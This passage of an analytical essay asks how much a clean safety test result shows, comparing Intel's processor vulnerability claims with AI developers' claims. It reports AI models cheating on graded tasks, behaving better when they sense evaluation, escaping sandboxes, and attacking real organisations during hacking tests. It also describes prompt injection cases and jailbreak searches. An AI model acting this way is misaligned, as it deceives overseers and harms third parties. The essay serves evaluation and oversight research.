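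Anthropic does not make the broadest claim. Kutasov and colleagues write that a score of 0 per cent is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations", and Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out catastrophic action by Claude. Anthropic also published most of the evidence against the broad reading, whereas the evidence against Intel's broad claim stayed under embargo for six months.

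Still, the qualifications are in a footnote and the closing paragraphs, while "never engage in blackmail" is near the top, in the sentence people are most likely to quote. People repeating the claim could easily leave out the qualifications, just as they could leave out "select" when repeating Intel's.

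## What a clean test result can show

Anthropic's claim about blackmail rests on counts of zero. Intel's claim about Cascade Lake also seemed to be confirmed by a zero, when the Graz team published two attacks and neither worked on the chip. How strongly a zero supports a claim depends on how the testers got it, and in the simplest case a formula can be used to calculate this.

### How much a zero rules out

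Suppose a model fails with the same probability p each time it does a task, and no run affects the next. It gets through one run without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n runs with probability

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a clean result would be a strange piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

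p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate. For small p, it is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with no complications, or had not yet had a disaster themselves.

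| Clean runs (n) | Upper limit | Shortcut, 3/n | Failures a day at the upper limit, with a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 29,500 |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% | 14,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1 |

So when a Claude model committed no covert sabotage in the 20 runs that Lynch and colleagues gave it, its true rate could still have been one in eight. Pooling the runs of all five Claude models gives 100 runs and lowers the upper limit on the rate to about 3 per cent, but that limit applies to the average of the five, and one of them could be a good deal worse.

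Factories use the same formula in reverse to decide how many items to test. Quality Digest gives it as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of items to test, C is the confidence wanted and R is the share of items that must be sound. If 59 items are tested and none fail, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the output is good. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, R is 0.999, and a tester needs just under 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

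A model with that failure rate would pass a 200-run test 82 per cent of the time. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 of them. That would be a scandal if the failures were blackmail rather than spelling mistakes, even though the vendor had reported the test result honestly.

After 20 clean runs the limit is 14 per cent, but this is not an estimate of the failure rate. Laplace's rule, which gave the forecasts for Intel's entries, estimates the rate at 1/22, or 4.5 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts who use the limit to be cautious can make worse decisions when they use it in later calculations. The paper advises being "candid" rather than "conservative" and combining the test result with everything else known about the risk. That seems right for someone deciding whether to deploy a model. It is less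 attractive for checking a vendor's claim, because the vendor would choose what else to count as known and could argue the estimate down, which it could not do with the cruder limit.

This limit assumes that the testers notice every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles, so 200 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Missed failures are a plausible concern, since Claude models mislabelled other models' transcripts in the case studies.

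### The limit covers only the situations sampled

The p in the formula is the failure rate in whatever situations the runs came from. If a test runs ten scenarios 20 times each without a failure, the limit for the 200 runs appears to be 1.5 per cent. But if the scenario largely decides what the model does, so that some scenarios nearly always lead to a failure and others never do, repeating a scenario adds little information. The test then contains closer to ten observations than 200, and the limit for ten is 26 per cent.

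Even the 26 per cent limit is optimistic, because it treats the ten scenarios as a random sample of the situations in which the model will be used, when usually someone wrote them. Repeating one scenario can push the limit for that scenario as close to zero as the budget allows, but it provides no evidence about untried scenarios. For example, a million runs of the two published ZombieLoad variants on Cascade Lake would not have revealed TAA.

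A test result also depends on which runs the tester counts. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of whether models could escape a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach) without alerting a monitor. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a success rate of 45 per cent for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox. That figure covers only the runs in which the model attempted to escape. The model refused in 64 per cent of its test runs, and a tester who counted refusals as safe runs would report a far lower rate. Either method is defensible, but readers need to know which one the tester used.

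Testers can improve the sample by taking it from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from conversations that users had with a recent model, with identifying details removed. It keeps the opening of each one and has the candidate model continue from there. The paper gives three reasons why ordinary tests may be poor predictors of behaviour in use: they cover too little, their prompts are unrepresentative, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested. Replaying real conversations helps with all three. For this kind of test, the 3/n limit is roughly a limit on the rate of failures in ordinary use, which is what a customer would like it to be.

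Replaying old conversations can still miss some failures. People may use a new model for things they never trusted the old one with, and the sample doesn't include those conversations. A failure that depends on an unusual situation will also be as rare in the sample as in real use, so finding it by replay could take millions of conversations.

### Searching instead of sampling

For rare failures it makes more sense to go looking. A tester who samples wants situations that are typical, while one who searches wants the situations most likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes much the same division, with fixed tests for known risks on one side and adversarial auditing, a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave, on the other. (Between them it places monitoring during training and use.)

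Processor researchers have been searching systematically for longer, and their methods differ mainly in how much they need to know beforehand.

The first method is to classify the known attacks and look for gaps. In 2018, the year Meltdown and Spectre were disclosed, new attacks were appearing quickly and under confusing names. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) arranges them in a tree by what triggers the discarded work. The first fork separates attacks that follow a wrong prediction (Spectre) from attacks that follow a failing instruction (Meltdown). Spectre attacks are then divided by which predictor the attacker misleads and how the attacker trains it. An attacker can train the victim's own branch or a different one that the predictor confuses with it, and can do either from inside the victim's program or from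 another program. That makes four strategies, and nobody had tried all of them against every predictor.

The team then tried the untested branches on Intel, AMD and ARM processors and found six attacks that others had overlooked. Four were new ways to train predictors. The other two were Meltdown variants, one that bypasses protection keys on Intel chips and one that bypasses an instruction for checking array bounds on both Intel and AMD. Where an attack didn't work, they marked the branch as a negative result, so readers can tell an attack that failed from one that nobody tried.

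The protection-key variant mattered later because a load with the wrong protection key was one of the two kinds of load that triggered the Ice Lake leak. Moghimi used the same classification to describe both.

But the tree could only show gaps among its own categories. Canella and colleagues wrote that replacing a failing instruction's data with a dummy value is enough to block Meltdown-type leaks in hardware. Intel's usual fix for MDS does roughly that. TAA bypassed the fix with a load that doesn't fail, so the tree's branch for failing instructions had no obvious place for it.

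A second method is to have a program generate the variations. Transynther, the tool that found the leak on Ice Lake, changes and recombines the building blocks of known Meltdown-type attacks, runs each result on the chip and checks whether data leaks. When first used, it rediscovered existing attacks and also found Medusa, a form of ZombieLoad aimed at the hardware that merges several small writes into one. Testers don't need to know in advance which combination will work, but on Ice Lake the tool took about 5,000 rounds to report one. A tester who stopped after 1,000 rounds might easily have got a clean result.

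Transynther still starts from known attacks, whereas Microsoft's Revizor, introduced by Oleksenko, Fetzer, Köpf and Silberstein in 2022, starts from a rule called a contract. The contract specifies what a program's execution may reveal to an observer, for instance the addresses it reads but not the values stored there. Revizor generates short random programs and runs each one with different inputs that should look identical to an observer under the contract. If the cache traces differ, the processor has leaked information the contract doesn't allow. Revizor can therefore detect a leak whether or not it resembles a known attack.

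Revizor found Spectre and MDS on Intel processors without being given a description of either, and it also found some new variants. Microsoft researchers later extended it to test the boundaries between programs, the operating system and virtual machines. Their report led AMD to investigate its own chips, and in July 2025 AMD disclosed a group of leaks called Transient Scheduler Attacks. One of them can reveal data from earlier writes to memory, similar to what Fallout did on Intel chips.

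A contract is closer than a list of CVE numbers to the broad reading of "not affected", because it specifies what must not leak by any means. A clean run of Revizor still doesn't prove that a processor meets the contract, since the tool tests only a tiny share of all possible programs and can detect only leaks that appear in the traces it measures. Language models have no obvious equivalent to such a contract, because a machine can check a rule like "never reveal these values", but "never act harmfully on your own motive" needs a judge.

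### What a failed search proves

Strictly, a failed search proves only that certain people, using certain tools for a certain time, found no failure. How far it should reassure anyone depends on how likely they were to find a failure if there was one. Call that probability s, and let q be the probability, before the search, that the weakness exists. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

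q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

If q is 20 per cent, the top of the range suggested earlier for a single "not affected" entry, a clean result from a search with a 90 per cent chance of success lowers it to about 2 per cent. A clean result lowers it only to 11 per cent if the search had a 50 per cent chance of success, and to 18 per cent if it had a 10 per cent chance.

Nobody knows s, but testers can get some idea of it by trying their method on systems with a known weakness. Transynther passed that check when it rediscovered existing attacks. The blackmail scenarios pass it too, since several other companies' models still resort to blackmail in them. However, a method that passes this check may still be poor at finding unfamiliar weaknesses.

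Whether a test finds a flaw can depend on the testers' effort and skill. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The institute's testers needed minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in the next, an improvement of about 40 times. They still found some bypass in every system they tested. A team with only an hour would probably have broken the older model and reported the newer one clean.

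A search that finds a failure, like the summer case studies, doesn't show how often the failure happens. A developer needs a sample to claim that a failure is rare, and also a very good search to claim that it doesn't occur.

### When the model can tell it is in a test

Everything so far assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. This is a safe assumption for processors, because a chip handles a researcher's load exactly as it would handle an attacker's. But a language model's input includes its instructions and surroundings, which may reveal that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the testers have sampled only situations that look like tests, and their limit applies only to those situations.

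The experiment on Sonnet 4.5's internal signals gives a rough idea of how large the error can be. The model did not blackmail anyone in 180 runs, which puts the upper limit on its blackmail rate at about 1.7 per cent. When the researchers suppressed the signs of a test, the rate was 7 per cent. Repeating the original test any number of times would not have revealed this difference.

Models have since come to recognise evaluations in nearly every run of some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs of one alignment test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to 凤凰网科技, wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical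 report behind AISI's post, finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

The figure of 96 per cent, though alarming, measures only how often the thought came up. A model may consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave as before. Judging a clean result requires knowing how often the recognition changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction.

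Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to this. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states goes through the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers can't correct the result without knowing the direction of the effect.

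The direct approach is to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see how it behaves. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, described Apollo's tests of this kind. Models did more covert harm when the researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when the researchers added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when an added opening line explained that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

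This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 had scored about zero for cheating on nearly every environment in a larger benchmark, and peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. But on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had real loopholes, the model exploited them. In some of the runs the grader marked as cheating, the model explained its solution so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader was wrong.

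OpenAI found the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model it was being evaluated had no significant effect on its performance. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it.

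These findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured how agents behave. That is at least a strong hint about the objective, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the objective was what mattered. If this explanation is right, the models most likely to produce a misleadingly clean result are those that correctly guess what the testers want to see, and counting how often a model mentions being tested will not identify them. The evidence is still thin, and the models come from different companies.

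*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo and OpenAI, states that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results. It has also prevented some tests. According to a forum post that quotes the Opus 4.6 system card (Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*), Apollo cited the model's strong awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. Opus 4.6 is one of the six models with a perfect score for blackmail. Testers also cannot be sure of detecting all such awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that it may be more common than the company believes.

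A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave more safely. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the evaluation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

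Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Either would produce the same clean score, so repeating the test would not show which is correct.

Developers shouldn't discount a bad result in the same way, even if the model took the people in the test to be simulated, because Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

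## Where AI models differ from processors

Processors have nothing like evaluation awareness, so Intel's record may not be a useful guide to AI developers' claims. That depends on which differences between chips and models make a vendor's claim more or less reliable.

### How far to carry the Intel record

One position is to distrust every negative claim until outsiders have confirmed it. Intel decided which attacks counted against its claim, left out one it knew about, and had a commercial interest in the assurance. AI developers have similar incentives and understand their products less well than Intel understands its processors. Wrongly trusting a claim also does more harm than wrongly distrusting it, because a customer may switch off a safeguard that was needed, as happened on Cascade Lake, rather than keep one that wasn't.

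In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The Decoder, a technology news site, argues that until developers fundamentally solve this problem, it is hard to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents.

Distrusting every vendor claim, though, discards information, because most of Intel's "not affected" entries held up. If people trust a precise claim backed by published tests no more than a slogan, developers also have little reason to pay for the tests.

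A customer could instead believe only what a claim literally says. If a vendor names a weakness and a version, outsiders can show that the claim is false, so the vendor has a reason to check first. On this view, the mistake in May 2019 was to read a statement about four catalogue entries as a promise about the buffers. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar approach in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, judging Anthropic's claims about its newest models one at a time. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the higher biology threshold, tentatively accepts that the risk from misalignment is low, and rejects the company's conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. Even on biology, Mowshowitz doubts that the same methods would detect a sudden jump in advance.

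This is a better policy, but Ice Lake's store-buffer entry was false as worded. Even a true claim about a test score can give a customer little information about the model in use.

The remaining option is to set the processors aside. Two chips from one company, which drew attention because researchers found vulnerabilities in them, are an odd sample for predicting anything about language models. The training of Claude or ChatGPT does not depend on how Intel designs a load port. AI developers also publish test results for successive models, which are more direct evidence.

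That argument is right about the numbers but weaker on Intel's mistakes, because none of them was specific to processors. Intel treated a list of known attacks as if it covered the whole family, shipped a protection that was switched off, and fixed one leak in a way that made another easier to exploit.

### Causes that engineers can find

Engineers can usually trace a leak in a chip to part of the design. Intel's engineers found that Ice Lake's store-buffer protection was present but inactive, and microcode stopped the leak. A vendor that knows the cause also knows which other products to check.

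A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and developers rarely know which of those numbers, or which training data, cause a given failing. When developers say a failing is gone, they usually mean it no longer appears in their tests. Other things being equal, this makes an AI developer's claim that a flaw is absent weaker than a chipmaker's.

Sometimes developers do find a cause. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that some simulated computer tasks used in training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. The model then cheated in related ways on computer tasks outside the training set. Anthropic audited every environment of this kind and removed the faulty ones from future training runs. If it later said that a successor had stopped guessing passwords, a known mechanism would support the claim, as one does for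 the blackmail claim. Mythos 5.1 had presumably already learned from the faulty tasks.

Chipmakers do not always have the full explanation either. The Graz team could not determine why loads in an aborting transaction receive stale data, and Intel blocked four ways for data to leak from the buffers but left a fifth open.

### What retraining changes

Production chips of the same stepping share a design, so a test on one is good evidence about the others if they run the same microcode. A new AI model has been through new training, which can unintentionally remove a weakness or bring one back.

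One of Anthropic's standard tests uses single, clearly harmful requests in seven languages. The table shows the share of answers that did not help with the harm. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The system prompt on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, includes safety instructions, while a business that builds on the model directly has to write its own system prompt.

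| Model | Released in 2026 | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | June | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Opus 5 | July | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Without a system prompt, harmful answers rose from 3.1 per cent for Fable 5 to 5.3 per cent for Fable 5.1. On claude.ai, the two models were practically equal. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then supply related practical detail. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the answers it marked as harmful also discouraged drug use. Still, the claim that Fable 5.1 is "as safe as its predecessor" would be true on claude.ai but false for a business using it without a system prompt. The safety of Coffee Lake Refresh similarly depended on the operating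 system's settings.

A release can also improve in one respect while getting worse in another. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported, but it refused malicious requests to agents at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison.

These differences are a reason not to assume that a clean result on one model holds for the next. But weaknesses can also survive retraining. Anthropic tested browser agents with attacks first developed against Opus 4.7, and the attacks still sometimes worked on much newer models that had no additional safeguards. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox and discovered that Fable 5 had used the same exploit.

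Anthropic relies on this continuity in its August risk report. It argues, as one step in its safety argument, that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Both points are reasonable, so a predecessor's record is useful evidence, but the developer still has to test the new model.

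### Faster fixes and shorter-lived claims

Intel needed six months to prepare for the disclosure of TAA and thirteen to release updates for L1DES. AI developers can move much faster. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections against its browser agent. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. After the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them and released it to all users.

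Quick fixes reduce the harm from a wrong claim and weaken the excuse for a long silence about a flaw. They don't help with models whose weights the developer has published, because it can't replace the copies. Quick fixes also make claims go out of date. A customer can keep using the same product after an update without knowing that an earlier test result applies to a different model.

OpenAI also risks repeating what VUSec accused Intel of. It gives priority in training to the attacks that currently succeed, which could mean fixing examples one batch at a time. OpenAI responds that the attacker keeps inventing new attacks, and that the company uses the results to improve monitoring and other safeguards as well as the model. That is a better process than waiting for researchers to send demonstrations. But OpenAI published no success rates with the announcement, so outsiders can't judge how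 well resistance to one class of attack carries over to the next.

### Access to the product

The Graz team rented a Cascade Lake machine in the cloud, and Moghimi tested an ordinary laptop chip. Neither needed Intel's permission. Outsiders can also test AI products on sale without the vendor's permission. VentureBeat reports that the security firm PromptArmor used a prompt injection to make Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, leak private data. The attack worked with Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

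An AI developer decides what to sell and to whom. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2. If Fable 5.2 won't help with a cyberattack, the reason may be the model or the safeguards around it.

Outside evaluators can learn more, but on terms they agree with the developer. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research, using API access and some information from Anthropic. Its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the launch, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Intel had some influence over processor research too, since VUSec cut parts of its paper at Intel's request, but VUSec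 could have run its attacks without Intel's cooperation.

Some of the evidence exists only in the developer's files. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth case. Staff had noticed only while assembling material for METR that the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It deserves credit for correcting the count, which nobody outside the company could have done.

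Developers have advantages over outside testers. OpenAI's automated attacker has access to the agent's reasoning, which the company hides from the public, and it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. So a developer's own search for weaknesses may be very good. But the lack of public contradiction supports a claim about a closed model less than it supports a claim about a chip that anyone can buy.

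### Rates instead of absences

One working attack is enough to refute a "Not Affected" entry. Many claims about AI models can't be refuted this way, because they describe how often something happens.

Developers say they don't expect to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. An agent has to read emails, documents and web pages to do its job, and any of them may contain an attacker's instructions. Intel's usual fix for MDS substitutes a zero whenever a certain kind of load fails, but there is no equally simple rule for telling a malicious sentence from a useful one.

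The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker to measure how often Anthropic's models follow planted instructions in coding tasks. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and Gray Swan then repeated the test with a stronger attacker. Probes are an extra safeguard that checks incoming material for planted instructions. All the models in the table used extended reasoning.

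| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate against the earlier attacker and the highest against the stronger one. With probes on, Fable 5.1 did best. Whether a model is "more resistant than its predecessor" can therefore depend on the attacker and the safeguards.

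These rates do not predict results in real use. Gray Swan optimised the stronger attacker on the same scenarios used to test it, which Anthropic considers far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions. But Anthropic also warns that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and cites research in which stronger attackers got past existing defences.

A low rate per attempt can also mislead, because an attacker can keep trying. In a separate benchmark of recorded attacks, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1 per cent for one attempt and 1.0 per cent after 15. An attacker can send the same email to 1,000 inboxes at very little cost. If each email had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

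The benchmark changes as well. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8 per cent, but by then the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test setup had changed. Comparing July's figure for Opus 5 with September's for Fable 5.1 would therefore underestimate the improvement.

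The Decoder's headline was based on no attacks succeeding across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, the 95 per cent upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 2.3 per cent. In September's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.09 per cent of attempts without safeguards and never with Anthropic's strongest set on, so the September zero was a result for the model and its safeguards together.

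Anthropic words its claims about jailbreaks more carefully. It says it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, meaning roughly one that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks, and adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. This claim is about the result of a search, which Anthropic describes for Fable 5.1. One outside team spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. The team did obtain a working exploit in four sessions, each time with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic adds that it does not expect its safeguards to be perfectly robust.

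Launch announcements are less consistent in making testable claims. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", which outsiders could check by running the same attacks on both models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use", but it is hard to say what result would show that to be false.

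### Reaching outside the sandbox

Rates also depend on which step of a failure the testers count. Anthropic's Siren test gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful for the task outside it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent models went beyond the sandbox in roughly 20 to 33 per cent of these tests, but misbehaved once outside much less often than earlier models had.

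Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* that the latest models misused credentials or files left within their reach in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of tests, compared with 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but a developer could give the same models a failure rate of either about 1 per cent or over 20 per cent, depending on whether it counted misuse or any step outside.

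Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports an improvement in the new model that fits this trend. This does not mean that recent models always stay inside the sandbox. O’Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96 per cent with measures such as telling the model the sandbox's rules and giving it a way to report weaknesses. If the rate started at one in three, a 96 per cent cut would still leave it at about one in 75.

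Mythos 5, which scored poorly in the simulation, also took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs of the UK institute's hacking tests. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use either.

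### What carries over

The 5 to 20 per cent starting guess for Intel's entries is the chance that a yes-or-no entry proves wrong. It does not apply to AI, because a claim that a model fails 3 per cent of the time cannot be wrong in the same way. Intel's three kinds of failure are still relevant, since each has a close counterpart in the AI record.

The stronger attacker affected Opus 5 roughly as TAA affected Cascade Lake. The low attack success rate measured with one attacker was accurate, but it was little help in predicting the rate with the next.

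Ice Lake's inactive protection resembles the four incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests, in which everyone relied on isolation that didn't exist. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Gray Swan made a smaller mistake of the same type when it labelled some test runs as "without thinking" although the models had been using extended reasoning. That label, like Ice Lake's MDS_NO bit, was wrong about the state of the system.

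The counterpart to Coffee Lake Refresh is Fable 5.1, where a safeguard against misuse apparently made prompt injection easier. The safeguard passes requests about hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the coding tests, it passed on 95 per cent of requests with the earlier attacker and about 64 per cent with the stronger one. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none worked on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself (369 in one test and 2,826 in the other). The comparison is imperfect because the requests that triggered the safeguard may also have contained the more effective attacks, and the two models did about equally well in the benchmark of recorded attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how the safeguards interact.

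An AI developer's claim therefore deserves about as much trust as its tests support, for the version and safeguards that were tested. Most of the differences from processors are reasons for more caution about anything beyond those tests. Developers seldom know the cause of a failing, each release needs new tests, and fewer outsiders can look for evidence against the claim. The main difference in the developers' favour is that they can fix problems faster. This limits the damage from a wrong claim but doesn't make the claim more likely to be right.

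## How to write a negative claim that can be checked

The software industry already has a standard format for "not affected" claims, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, vendors whose products might contain it have to tell customers whether those products do. VEX lets vendors answer in a form that other software can read.

### What a VEX statement contains

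The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) hosted the group that developed the VEX format. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) requires each statement to give the status of one or more named products for exactly one vulnerability. The status is "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". The document containing the statement must name its author, who may be a third party, and give the dates it was first issued and last changed. VEX is mainly for software, but a footnote allows hardware too.

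"Not affected" means customers don't have to do anything. Whoever makes the claim should support it with one of five standard justifications or explain the reason in free text. The examples in the table come from CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a guide to the justifications.

| Justification | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't contain the vulnerable component | A product with no Java code can't be affected by the flaw in Log4j, a Java library |
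| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there without the vulnerable code | The compiler removed the function |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product never runs the vulnerable code | A program uses an encryption library only for random numbers, and the flaw is elsewhere in the library |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The code runs, but an attacker can't steer it | A fixed setting blocks user input to the function |
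| Inline mitigations already exist | A built-in protection stops the attack | The device has a firewall that its user can't change |

Intel's hardware fix for MDS would come under the last of these. CISA accepts a built-in protection only if neither the attacker nor the user can disable it and it completely prevents exploitation by "known attack vectors". Ice Lake laptops shipped with their store-buffer protection off, so this justification would have been false for them. KPTI, the software defence against Meltdown, gave older machines protection by accident, but it wouldn't have qualified either, because an administrator can turn it off.

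The developers of DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, recommend trying the justifications in the order of the table, because the earlier ones are stronger claims and easier to verify. They warn that nobody can audit a mitigation they can't locate, and that if someone later removes the mitigation, the claim becomes false without anyone noticing.

Software acts on VEX statements much as Linux acts on the MDS_NO bit. DefectDojo, for example, raises an active warning only for the status "affected". It records a "not affected" entry as a false alarm or as already mitigated, depending on the justification, so a wrong entry can hide a real flaw from the people who would have fixed it.

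Two current specifications implement the format. *OpenVEX*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), is minimal and lets a later statement override an earlier one. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), from the standards body OASIS, is more elaborate. Its version 2.0 became an international standard in May 2025 (OASIS, 2025). The draft *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (OASIS, 2026) adds the status "unknown" for cases that nobody is investigating and that may never have an answer.

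### What the format leaves out

A VEX statement covers a named vulnerability, and the guide to the justifications excludes attacks involving future or unknown risks. Intel could have issued four correct VEX statements about Cascade Lake in May 2019, one for each MDS entry, and customers would still have had no warning of TAA.

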